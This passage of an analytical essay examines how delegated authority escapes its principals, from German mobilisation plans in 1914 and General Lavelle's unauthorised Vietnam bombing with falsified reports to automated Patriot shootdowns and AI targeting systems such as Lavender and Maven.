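The two generals were also answering different questions. The Kaiser had asked for the whole army, and Moltke said it would arrive unfit to fight. Staabs was describing the transfer of four of the seven western armies, leaving three to guard against France. Both could be right, Staabs about the trains and Moltke about the supplies. According to his own account of that afternoon, printed in the *Erinnerungen*, Moltke told the Kaiser that forces of any size could go east once the planned deployment was complete, but that the deployment must not be changed. The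 Kaiser could therefore send troops against Russia only after seven armies had gathered in the west.

He could not test that answer, because the officers who could have checked it worked for Moltke and an independent study would have taken weeks. Like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, he did better to accept the advice than to risk the army on a guess. This was true whether Moltke was right, mistaken or bluffing. A principal who cannot check a subordinate's claim that something is impossible has already lost real authority over that choice.

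Time pressure made this worse. France mobilised on the same afternoon as Germany, and every general staff believed that delay would be disastrous. Herwig reports that the French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his cabinet on 31 July that France would lose 15 to 20 kilometres of territory for each day it waited. If the French had attacked during the ten days Staabs needed, Germany would have lost 150 to 200 kilometres at the same rate.

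The generals probably exaggerated the danger of waiting. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1984) argues that machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage, while Europeans increasingly believed that attackers had the advantage. If he is right, three German armies could have defended the west for some time, and waiting was safer than it looked. But the Kaiser and the Tsar got their estimates of the risk from the officers who had written the plans.

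Germany and Russia could have kept a second option open much more easily in peacetime. Germany would have had to revise its eastern plan each year, and Russia to draw up a schedule for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. By the time their rulers asked for these options, switching would have meant ten days of confusion for Germany, by the most hopeful estimate, and an unknown delay for Russia in facing its strongest enemy.

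### Timetables or choices

The historian A. J. P. Taylor drew the strongest conclusion, that railway timetables had imposed the war on Europe's statesmen. In his account, governments used mobilisation as a threat, expecting the other side to back down, but "The deterrent failed to deter" (*War by Time-Table*, 1969). The plans, above all the German one, left no pause between making the threat and carrying it out, so once the trains were moving, events followed the generals' schedules.

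Trachtenberg disputed this in a 1990 article, "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914". He argued that the political leaders had not lost control, because they understood what mobilisation meant when they ordered it. The evidence that Russia's leaders understood this is good. Germany had warned the Russian government that a general mobilisation would bring a German one, and that this meant war. On 25 July the British ambassador told Sazonov that if Russia mobilised, Germany would probably declare war at once. The Tsar's remark about sending men to their deaths makes little sense unless he knew that the order he was being asked to sign meant war.

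In his 2017 essay Trachtenberg accepts more of the opposing case. When the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned of Russia's partial mobilisation on 29 July, he changed course, and at three the next morning he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. Grey was also moving towards a compromise. Trachtenberg calls the argument that Russia's general mobilisation cut these efforts short "largely correct". But he adds that Bethmann and Grey became interested in a settlement only because the military preparations had made war look likely. Without the mobilisations, there might have been no negotiations.

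Herwig rejects Taylor's thesis entirely. He argues that in every capital, at most a dozen people chose war after weighing the alternatives. The Austro-Hungarian chief of staff had urged war for years, and his government had refused each time. Generals elsewhere also pressed for mobilisation, but got it only once the politicians had decided to fight. This is strong evidence that the generals could not start a war by themselves. Yet Herwig also notes that Wilhelm and Nicholas both said no during the crisis, and that their advisers then persuaded them to change their minds. Much of the argument used to persuade Nicholas rested on a technical claim that he could not check.

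Leaders can know exactly what an order will lead to and still be unable to tell whether a milder one would work. Trachtenberg's evidence is mostly about whether leaders knew what their orders would lead to, while the episodes with Moltke and Yanushkevich are about whether they could judge the alternatives. Taylor goes too far, because Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia, Russia's decision to resist it and Germany's promise of support were political choices that no timetable required. But the planners determined what kind of war could follow. Once Germany decided to fight Russia over Serbia, its army was ready only for a war that began with an invasion of Belgium and France.

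That invasion also helped bring Britain, which had guaranteed Belgian neutrality, into the war. The choice of route had begun as a military question about how to get round the French army. It is uncertain how much the invasion influenced Britain's decision, since Herwig thinks the cabinet acted mainly from fear of a German victory.

The Kaiser deliberately gave the General Staff some of its authority. Moltke's widow, who published his papers to defend his reputation, writes in her preface to the *Erinnerungen* that he agreed to become chief of staff only if the Kaiser did not interfere personally in military command. The Kaiser kept to this through eight years of peace. He had not agreed to let the staff choose Germany's enemies, but because he had given up command of operations, he was poorly placed to notice when its plans began to determine who those enemies would be.

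This case answers Kahn's test unusually directly, because both rulers were offered the outcome and tried to refuse it. But they refused only part of it, since the Kaiser still wanted to fight Russia and the Tsar still wanted to threaten Austria-Hungary. The political scientist Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the 2017 exchange, argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one, as perhaps its last chance to fight before Russia grew too strong. If so, the lack of an eastern plan thwarted the Kaiser for an evening but did not deny most of his government anything it wanted.

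The general staffs gained most of the influence, but it fell well short of strategic control. Moltke could keep the army from going straight to the east by saying that its deployment could not be changed. He still needed the Kaiser's signed order to start the war he had prepared for, and he could not ensure its success. The advance into France failed at the Marne within six weeks, and the Kaiser replaced him.

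## Rules of engagement and the Lavelle bombing missions

The generals of 1914 gained influence by writing the plans. A field commander can also gain it by interpreting an order, since someone has to decide what it means when it is applied. Rules of engagement are standing orders that tell armed forces when, where and against what they may use force, whether a person or an AI system picks the target. The government that issues them decides what kind of war to fight, but delegates the decision to fire because nobody in the capital can judge whether a particular gun is about to shoot at an aircraft.

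Many armies combine such rules with mission command, in which a superior states the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. The practice is usually traced to the Prussian army of the elder Moltke, who expected events to make any detailed order out of date. An officer told to keep the enemy from crossing a river before nightfall may choose where to dig in, and may leave a bridge to defend a ford upstream if the ford turns out to matter more. Subordinates stay within the strategy only if they know what their superior wants and the superior learns what they did.

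Both conditions failed in the American air war over Vietnam. In the summer of 1971, General John Lavelle took command of the Seventh Air Force, which ran US air operations from Saigon. By the following spring, the Air Force had removed him for bombing North Vietnam without permission. He maintained until his death in 1979 that he had permission.

### "Activated against"

The United States stopped regular bombing of North Vietnam in 1968 to help peace talks, but kept sending reconnaissance aircraft. When the North Vietnamese shot one down, Washington added fighter escorts and let them make "protective reaction" strikes on missile or gun sites that fired at American aircraft. Technicians later perfected a receiver that sounded a tone in the pilot's headset when a missile's guidance radar locked on, a few seconds before launch, and Washington widened the rule to match. Under the version Lavelle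 inherited, quoted in *Examining the Lavelle Affair* (Clodfelter, 2026), fighters could strike any missile or anti-aircraft site in the southern part of North Vietnam that "fires at or is activated against" American aircraft.

The rules reached the crews as a pile of telegrams and directives. Lavelle joked that the F-4 fighter had a second crew member to carry the rules in a briefcase, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lavelle* (2006). He also testified, in the House Armed Services Committee's *Unauthorized Bombing of Military Targets in North Vietnam* (1972), that the rules were fairly specific but still needed some interpretation.

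Late in 1971 the North Vietnamese linked their missile batteries to their long-range radars, which were always on and which American receivers could not detect. A battery could now follow an aircraft without switching on its own radar until just before launch. General Creighton Abrams, Lavelle's superior and the commander of US forces in Vietnam, blamed the tactic for the loss of two aircraft in December. Lavelle concluded that the whole network was "activated against" every American aircraft from the moment it entered North Vietnam. That reading was defensible, but it meant that the condition for a strike was always met.

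He had already begun to stretch the rule in other ways:

| Date | Target | What was new | Reaction from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 November 1971 | Two airfields | Crews planned the attack beforehand, expecting to come under fire, and did | The Air Force chief of staff complained about poor bombing |
| 5 January 1972 | A radar station | The target was a ground control radar that guided enemy fighters, not one of their airfields | The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw the logic but told Abrams not to do it again |
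| 23 January | One of the same airfields | Nobody fired, and Lavelle counted the radar network as the reaction | The chairman of the Joint Chiefs praised the raid to the President |
| Late January to 8 March | Air defences and other military targets | Crews assumed a reaction before take-off | None until a sergeant complained |

By his own account, Lavelle's superiors had encouraged him. *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes* (Aloysius and Patrick Casey, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2007) reports that the Joint Chiefs turned down requests for wider authority to bomb airfields but urged commanders to make the most of the authority they had. Lavelle said that the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, privately told him to interpret the rules liberally in the field instead of asking Washington for a ruling, and promised to back him. Clodfelter dates this talk to early November, before the first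 disputed strike, while Air & Space Forces Magazine dates it to 8 December. If the later date is right, the talk cannot explain how the widening began.

Lavelle also heard that General John Vogt, speaking for the Joint Chiefs at a conference in Honolulu, had called for more aggression and promised not to question targets. But Vogt said in 1978 that he had told the commanders they could not fire until the enemy fired, but could then hit back as hard as they liked.

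The Air Force's inspector general eventually counted 28 unauthorised missions, made up of 147 sorties, or flights by single aircraft. Clodfelter (2016), in *Violating Reality*, compares these with the 25,000 to 40,000 sorties the Seventh Air Force flew in the same four months, which makes the disputed sorties about half a percent of the total. A list at the Senate hearings had 24 missions and 137 sorties, and Lavelle put the number of missions at 20 or fewer.

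Clodfelter, a retired National War College professor who wants Lavelle exonerated, argues that Lavelle never broke the rules. He points out that Lavelle refused to attack sixty tanks because they were not air defences. But Lavelle conceded that his interpretations for some important targets were "probably beyond the literal intention of the rules". Some of the falsified reports also listed a missile or gun site when the real target was a truck or a supply area, and the argument about radar could not justify those strikes.

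### Two sets of reports

After the strike on 23 January, the reconnaissance crew radioed that it had succeeded and that there had been no enemy reaction. Lavelle, who was in the command post, said they could not report "no reaction". He later explained that he had wanted the crew to report hostile radar. His director of operations, Major General Alton Slay, understood him to mean that crews had to report an enemy reaction on every such mission, whether or not there had been one. Slay passed this on to the wing at Udorn in Thailand, which flew 25 of the 28 missions.

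The official report form allowed only four kinds of enemy reaction: missiles, anti-aircraft guns, small arms and fighters. Radar was not among them, so the analysts at Udorn chose guns and then had to invent the details. On 25 January Sergeant Lonnie Franks, an intelligence specialist, debriefed two airmen who said that nobody had fired at them but that they had orders to report otherwise. His supervisor told him to "make it look real", and Franks wrote down ten to fifteen rounds of anti-aircraft fire.

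Meanwhile, the wing was sending Slay accurate accounts of the same missions through a restricted channel, and Slay gave them to Lavelle. In February President Richard Nixon asked for daily news of the war, and according to Clodfelter the accurate summaries then went through Abrams and Laird to the White House. These summaries covered 70 percent of the disputed strikes, and no complaint came back.

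Nobody could have detected the problem from the official reports, because each one recorded an enemy reaction followed by a strike, as the rule required. Hardly anyone read them. A computer took the data from punch cards, and Slay doubted that anyone above the rank of sergeant looked at the result. Lavelle said the cards went "from airman to airman", as WGBH's *Family Fights for Honor of Rogue Vietnam General* (2012) quotes him, and that he never saw them. The accurate reports went only to people who had ordered the strikes or had no objection to them. Nobody was responsible for comparing the two sets of reports, although a comparison would have revealed the falsification at once.

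Udorn's commander, Colonel Charles Gabriel, knew that the two versions differed and guessed that the official one was a cover story for readers who had no need to know. That was a reasonable guess in 1972, because the government had for years described hundreds of daily bombing missions in Laos as "armed reconnaissance", and the Air Force had kept two sets of records for Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia.

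Franks could not take his complaint to the wing's inspector general, who was also its deputy commander and already knew, so he wrote to Senator Harold Hughes of Iowa instead. The letter reached General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, on 8 March, and the Air Force's inspector general left for Saigon the next day. Everybody he interviewed talked freely. After seeing the false reports, Lavelle asked three of his staff whether anyone could fill in the form truthfully for the missions he had been ordering. They said no, and he stopped the strikes.

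The one other warning sign was ambiguous. On 21 March Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Seventh Air Force that the rising number of protective reaction strikes since January was attracting attention in Washington and in the press. But the North Vietnamese had also fired more than 200 missiles between November and February, compared with about 20 in the same months a year earlier, so applying the rule honestly would also have produced more strikes.

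Ryan recalled Lavelle in late March, and the Air Force announced that he was retiring "for personal and health reasons". About a month later, Congress began questioning that explanation. In October the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 2 against a proposal to retire him as a lieutenant general, leaving him a major general, two ranks below his rank in Saigon. The Defense Department's chief lawyer said in 1973 that the airfield raid of 23 January was the only one of the missions on which investigators could show there had been no enemy fire.

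### What Nixon wanted

In 2002 and 2003 the government released recordings from Nixon's White House that changed the case. On 3 February 1972 Ellsworth Bunker, the ambassador to South Vietnam, asked on Abrams's behalf for permission to bomb missile sites before they fired. According to the official transcript, the State Department's *Conversation Among President Nixon, the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Nixon replied that protective reaction "should include preventive-reaction". He said Abrams could hit missile sites but must call the strikes ordinary protective reaction and keep them out of his briefings. Nixon asked, "Who the hell's going to say that they didn't fire?"

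In the autumn of 1971, Nixon had already asked for "any kind of a provocation" that would justify a strike (Moss and Nichter 2010, *It's a bad rap for him*). In June 1972, after learning why Lavelle had been removed, Nixon told his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that he had explained to Laird what protective reaction meant: "He winks, he says, 'Oh, I understand.'" Two weeks later Nixon told reporters that Lavelle had exceeded his authority and that it was proper to remove him.

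The tapes are strong evidence of what Nixon wanted, but weaker evidence that he had authorised what Lavelle did. The conversation with Bunker took place three months after the first disputed strikes and covered missile sites, not airfields or trucks. The Caseys, who side with Lavelle, found no direct evidence that Bunker passed the instruction on. Moss and Nichter place the decisive moment a day earlier, when Moorer said that commanders would need case-by-case approval to attack missile sites and Nixon answered, "Let's change that." But Nixon and Moorer were discussing what to do once North Vietnam had launched its expected invasion, which was still eight weeks away.

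Nixon had also set a limit. He was about to visit China, North Vietnam's ally, and wanted no strikes on the North from 17 February until 1 March. Lavelle's command carried out seven strikes in that period.

An Air Force board that corrects military records decided in 2009 that Lavelle had acted with authority, and in 2010 President Barack Obama asked the Senate to restore his rank. The leaders of the Armed Services Committee, Carl Levin and John McCain, refused that December. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Clearing the Air on Lavelle* (2023), they considered the tapes insufficient proof and pointed to the seven strikes. They also noted that Laird had contradicted himself, since he said in 2007 that he had authorised planned strikes, but a 2008 biography described him as disagreeing with Abrams's request for them. Finally, they thought the board had given too little weight to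 the false reports.

Kissinger sided with the committee. "There were no authorizations from the president," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Decades-long push for a general's exoneration gains new urgency* (2010). But in the transcript of 3 February, Nixon says that Abrams can hit missile sites, and Kissinger answers "Right." Kissinger's denial holds only if an authorisation has to be a formal order. Charles Stevenson, who had worked for the committee in 1972, made the narrower point that nobody had shown the Oval Office talk ever became a formal order.

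The Air Force then asked William Webster, a former director of the FBI, to review the case. He concluded in 2015 that the strikes had the "implicit and oral approval" of Lavelle's superiors and of Nixon, but that Lavelle bore some responsibility for the false reports because he had not made his meaning clear. On Webster's recommendation, Congress raised Lavelle to lieutenant general in its defence act for 2025, one rank short of full restoration. Clodfelter objects that Webster's team never saw important documents that were still classified when it finished its review.

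Webster's finding fits the evidence better than either of the simpler accounts. Nobody has produced a written order that gave Lavelle wider authority, but that is weak evidence that nobody granted it, because people who want a result without the responsibility for it avoid written orders. An officer who followed Laird's reported advice, for example, would give his superiors the bombing they wanted, and if it came to light they could point to the written rule and say that he broke it.

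Authority given by hints also lacks clear limits. If Bunker never told Saigon that it could hit missile sites, he may not have passed on the ban covering Nixon's China trip either. Clodfelter adds that Nixon received daily reports of air strikes while he was in China. Nixon himself approved two of the raids on the inspector general's list, against heavy artillery on 16 and 17 February.

### Tight rules and loose ones

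Lavelle's defenders have a good argument that strict central control was getting airmen killed. A pilot who had to wait for a lock-on might have no time to evade the missile. Commanders could stay within the rule by "trolling", or sending in aircraft as bait to draw fire. Lavelle said that the Navy did this and that he would not. The results were no better when Washington planned the attacks. In the last week of December 1971 it ordered 1,000 sorties against the North, timed for when students were away from their campuses and less likely to protest. Five aircraft and seven airmen were lost in the operation, which had no apparent military value according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The day after it ended, the same kinds of targets were off limits again.

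Clodfelter says that no aircraft were lost on the disputed missions, and that two weeks after Lavelle stopped them a missile brought down a gunship with thirteen men aboard. That doesn't show that continuing the strikes would have prevented the loss. But the invasion he had been trying to hinder began on 30 March, and on 7 April, the day the Air Force announced his retirement, US forces received unrestricted authority to bomb the North.

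But a commander in Saigon could judge the danger from a radar far better than how a raid would look in Beijing. Vogt said the White House wanted to appear restrained because that helped it in negotiations, some of which Kissinger was conducting in secret. A subordinate under mission command cannot keep to an aim that his superiors are hiding from him. Loose rules also did harm further down the chain of command. Anyone who delegates depends on subordinates' reports, and Ryan thought Lavelle's worst offence, ahead of the bombing itself, was putting his subordinates in a position where they had to falsify theirs.

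A clear ruling would have helped more than a tighter or looser rule. Abrams told Moorer and Ryan about the linked radars on 6 January, and somebody in Washington could have decided whether those radars counted as "activated against" crews. Moorer's message of 21 March was supposed to settle the matter. It told crews to strike only when enemy defences fired at them or were "activated against" them, but it did not define "activated against".

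Washington had delegated a judgment about self-defence, and over four months commanders used that authority to carry out a series of planned attacks on a country the United States said it was bombing only in response. Whether the principal would have refused depends on who counts as the principal. Nixon wanted much of this bombing, though not during his trip. The Joint Chiefs refused wider authority when commanders asked for it, then praised a raid carried out as if they had granted it. Congress had no chance to refuse, because the attacks were kept secret partly to stop it from finding out.

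Reversal was easy compared with 1914, because Lavelle ended the strikes with a single order and Washington could have made him do so at any point. He had been able to choose targets that the written rule prohibited, but this fell far short of strategic control, because he could not change the aims of the war and Ryan removed him within three weeks of reading the sergeant's letter. Nixon gained more from the arrangement, because he got bombing that he could deny having ordered. Congress lost out, since it was paying for the war and could not see how he was fighting it.

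## AI in air defence and targeting

In Vietnam, people had to judge whether a radar was "activated against" an American aircraft. Modern air defence leaves much of that judgment to software, and a human operator may have only seconds to overrule it. Armies have since extended the practice to attack, with software that proposes whom or what to bomb. A person usually still approves each strike, but approval means little if they lack the time or information to refuse.

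### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and incoming missiles. Its software tracks each object the radar detects and classifies it largely by how it flies. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes.

When the US Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the system's automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that one of the contractor's engineers told him they had adapted the mode from Safeguard, which was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are much easier to make.

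In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because people cannot keep up with every step of intercepting a ballistic missile. The results looked excellent, and the Army came to rely on the mode while reducing its crews' training and experience. Hawley argued against this in 1992, without success. The results may not have justified the Army's confidence. According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), official statistics credited the Patriot with destroying 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put the share below 9 percent.

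In March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) traces how it happened. The transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably lost power without the airmen knowing. The Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, covered all such missiles worldwide instead of only those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado met those criteria. The crew could not see the wider air picture because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

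The crew had learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. According to the British inquiry, they had about a minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. In a minute they could have held fire and watched, but in ten seconds they could do little except trust the classification or ignore it. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the existing rules.

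Commanders then put the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before a battery fired. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare the launchers, not to fire them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile hit a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

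American Patriots fired on eleven targets in that war, and two of them were friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, still judged the missile defence a substantial success, since the Patriots had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and none did any damage. But it identified three failings:

- The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises.
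- Air defence units did not share a common picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- The largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

The last of these made even a very accurate system dangerous. The board estimated that about 60 batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. At a rate of one serious error per million observations, several errors would be likely. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

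The Air Force had already gone further after the second shootdown, banning Patriots from firing without its explicit permission, even in self-defence. That one order restored human control, but Hawley says it "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at targets the Patriots were protecting.

### A standard nobody announced

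Bode and Watts argue that air defence has lowered the accepted standard of human control in general. They catalogued the automated features of 28 systems from around the world and studied four systems that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. As software took over more tasks, operators went from controlling a weapon to watching it. They now have to intervene only when something goes wrong, after long periods with little to do and little practice.

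Each step had a military reason, usually that threats had become faster or more numerous. But once many armies work this way, their officers come to regard a few seconds of supervision as an appropriate role for a human. Bode and Watts call this an unspoken norm, because governments practise it without stating or debating it. They argue that it undercuts the United Nations talks, under way since 2014, on whether the law should require "meaningful human control" over weapons.

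For about twenty years, US rules had required "positive human control" of automated missile defences, but nobody had clearly defined it. Hawley writes that decision-makers considered the requirement met even if it meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". In his 2007 report, he says that developers and users "edged into" the situation of 2003 as the Patriot gained features and its operators' job changed, but their training did not change to match.

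The four shootdowns are weaker evidence for a general decline. Bode and Watts chose failures, which can't show how often operators correctly overrule a machine. Automation also wasn't always the problem. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after disregarding instruments that showed its flight path correctly. The Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, but was probably operating its system manually. Iran said the crew had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, and the software would probably not have confused the two because they fly so differently.

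Officials also explicitly limited the Patriot twice, through the original guidance against automatic mode and the Air Force's 2003 order. They could therefore tighten control when they chose to. Bode and Watts are more convincing about the period between those decisions, when the Army openly adopted a method of shooting down missiles without openly deciding how little a human operator needed to understand.

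### Lavender

An air defence crew reacts to an apparent attack, while a targeting system can produce names and places for months, and its users choose how many to pursue. The best-known case is Lavender. Israeli intelligence officers interviewed for *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an article in the Israeli magazine +972, said the army used the system after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 to mark suspected militants in Gaza for assassination. Democracy Now! reports that it marked up to 37,000 people.

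According to the officers, the army gave sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without checking the underlying intelligence. Longreads (2024) quotes one who called the human role a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that rate, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check was meant only to confirm that the target was a man, so spending longer on it would not have caught men whom the system had wrongly linked to Hamas.

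The army knew that Lavender made mistakes. Ynetnews reports that it approved extensive use of the system after a random sample suggested 90 percent accuracy. If that rate held across the list, about 3,700 people did not belong on it, although the army did not necessarily attack everyone listed. The number of people listed depended on the threshold officers set for counting someone as an operative, as one of them told Abraham. Fortune (2024) reports that before the war the army had reserved this kind of targeting for senior operatives it had assessed thoroughly.

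The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied most of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists. It also said that analysts must verify each target independently and that commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike. The IDF denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

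The two accounts are partly compatible. The IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did under pressure to supply more targets. Analysts could be required to examine every target and still spend only 20 seconds on each. But the two sides contradict each other on whether the army authorised this shortcut. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to a system used more for speed than accuracy, but that nobody can fully check the reports unless the army opens its systems to outsiders. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

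If the officers are right, commanders chose to accept Lavender's lists, tolerated its error rate and demanded more targets, so Lavender gained little authority beyond what they knowingly gave it. Goodfriend (2024), in *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, likewise holds Israel's senior commanders responsible, along with global technology companies. The officer with 20 seconds to review each target had much less authority than the commanders, and much less than the approval procedure suggested.

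### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. They used the Maven Smart System, a platform built on Palantir software, which combines intelligence and helps find and select targets.

Planners can prepare the first day's target list long before a war, so that day's rate of a thousand targets, or one every 86 seconds, is a weaker guide to review time than the pace over the rest of the month. At roughly 400 targets a day, ten reviewers working ten-hour days would have 15 minutes for each target, and a hundred reviewers would have two and a half hours. The US military has not said how many people did this work, so the pace alone doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the targets.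 But whoever sets the pace and the staffing also decides how much checking is possible.

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation into the strike. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that old satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had contributed. The headline overstates AI's role, because the officials described it as one of several causes and the Pentagon has not published its findings.

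It is also unclear who approved the strike and what they saw. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but a reviewer who sees an old image of a military compound and a recommendation to strike it can still approve the strike in good faith, and spending longer on the same image would not reveal the school.

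Central Command later tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software that compares every target with recent images could well prevent another strike like the one in Minab, but people will then depend on one system to detect another's errors.

Better targeting software might still spare civilians overall, though early experience is discouraging. Writing for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the first American experiments with Maven in Somalia in *Maven's dawn*. Civilian harm rose, and Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced it. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017, so AI may not have caused the rise.

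### Can AI stay tactical?

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that limiting AI to tasks such as finding targets or flying drones, while people keep the decisions about war and peace, would do little to contain its strategic effects. Many officers and officials would accept AI within those limits. The OODA loop is the American strategist John Boyd's model of combat, in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. Orienting means making sense of what one sees, using experience, culture and knowledge of the wider situation. Johnson argues that machines can't do this reliably in war, where data are poor and the enemy adapts.

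Johnson gives several reasons why the effects would spread from tactics to strategy. Commanders base their decisions on information the software has already sorted and interpreted, so its analysis becomes hard to separate from their judgment. Fast, closely connected systems leave little time to correct a mistake before it affects other units. A minor clash can also have large political consequences, because rival states try to read each other's intentions from small incidents. These mechanisms are plausible, but Johnson supports them mainly with theories of war and complex systems, not with cases in which a tactical AI system changed a government's strategy.

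In their 2022 article "Prediction and Judgment", the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay treat AI as a cheap source of prediction, meaning the use of available information to fill in what is missing. Judgment is deciding what matters and how much. They argue that cheaper prediction makes judgment more valuable, because someone still has to decide what the predictions are for. They expect automation to work well only where the data are good and people can state clearly in advance what they want. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) makes a similar case about the Iran strikes.

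Deciding how sure to be before striking a suspect requires a judgment about the value of a correct strike, V, and the harm of a mistaken one, C. Let p be the probability that the suspect is a militant. Leaving out bystanders, a strike is worth making only if pV exceeds (1−p)C, or equivalently if p exceeds C/(V+C).

| Harm of a mistaken strike, relative to the value of a correct one | Probability required |
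|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as great | 90% |
| 99 times as great | 99% |

The software can estimate the probability that a person is a valid target, but only people can decide how good a correct killing is and how bad a mistaken one is. An army that attacks everyone on a list that is 90 percent accurate is treating a mistaken killing as at most nine times as bad as a correct one is good. Officers may never state that ratio, but a threshold applies it to everyone on the list. A junior officer who later reviews a single name is relying on a moral and strategic judgment that looks like a technical setting.

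Johnson disagrees with Goldfarb and Lindsay less than their different emphases suggest. He cites their article and also concludes that AI makes human involvement more important. But a greater need for human judgment doesn't ensure that anyone will exercise it. The Patriot's automatic mode required more expertise from its crews, yet the Army gave them less training. Goldfarb and Lindsay explain well what armies should do with AI, but Johnson better explains why armies may fail to do it.

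A war game at the research organisation RAND gave some support to Johnson's concern about escalation. In "Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines" (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues describe an imagined future crisis in Asia involving the United States, its allies, China and North Korea. The players had advanced autonomous forces and could choose how much to let the machines decide. They signalled resolve by giving the machines more freedom. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation, much as trading programs deepened the 2010 market crash by reacting to one another.

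The researchers also warned that machines might miss signals that an opponent wants to back down, which a human commander might notice. The game was exploratory, and its players may have acted on their own expectations about AI, so it is weak evidence of how likely such escalation is. But it shows how hard the tactical limit is to maintain, because a rival government can interpret a tactical setting, such as letting a ship fire without asking, as a threat.

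### Who gained control

The militaries in these cases delegated different tasks. The US Army let the Patriot classify targets and, in automatic mode, fire at them. Israel's commanders reportedly let Lavender choose suspects. American commanders had Maven recommend targets for the campaign in Iran that the president had ordered.

Only the Patriot case clearly shows drift. The Army would not have authorized the shootdowns, and its first guidance had ruled out the mode that made them likely. In the seconds before a launch, real authority lay mostly with the software and the engineers who had written its criteria years earlier. But the software was built only to shoot down what it classified as a threat, and the engineers were not directing the war. In the F-18 case, nobody had gained control over the decision to fire.

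In Gaza, the evidence suggests that control lay with the people who set the thresholds and target categories. They could obtain far more targets by changing a setting or relaxing a check, and they could have reversed the change. By Kahn's test, they are unlikely to have refused the outcome, since they had asked for it. It is harder to say whether Israel's government would have refused it, because the public record doesn't show how much ministers knew about the error rate or the 20-second reviews.

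The Iran campaign had a large strategic effect without giving anyone strategic control. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. The Maven software had helped commanders hit thousands of targets, but neither they nor the president could turn those strikes into the victory they wanted. Maven did not choose the campaign's strategy, although a steady supply of targets may have made that strategy easier to continue.

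Delegation was easiest to reverse where someone could issue a simple order, as the Air Force did in 2003, but doing so gave up the speed that the army had automated to gain. Reversal is harder for an army that has cut its analysts, because it can switch off the software immediately but needs years to train people to do the work without it.

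## Trading and pricing algorithms

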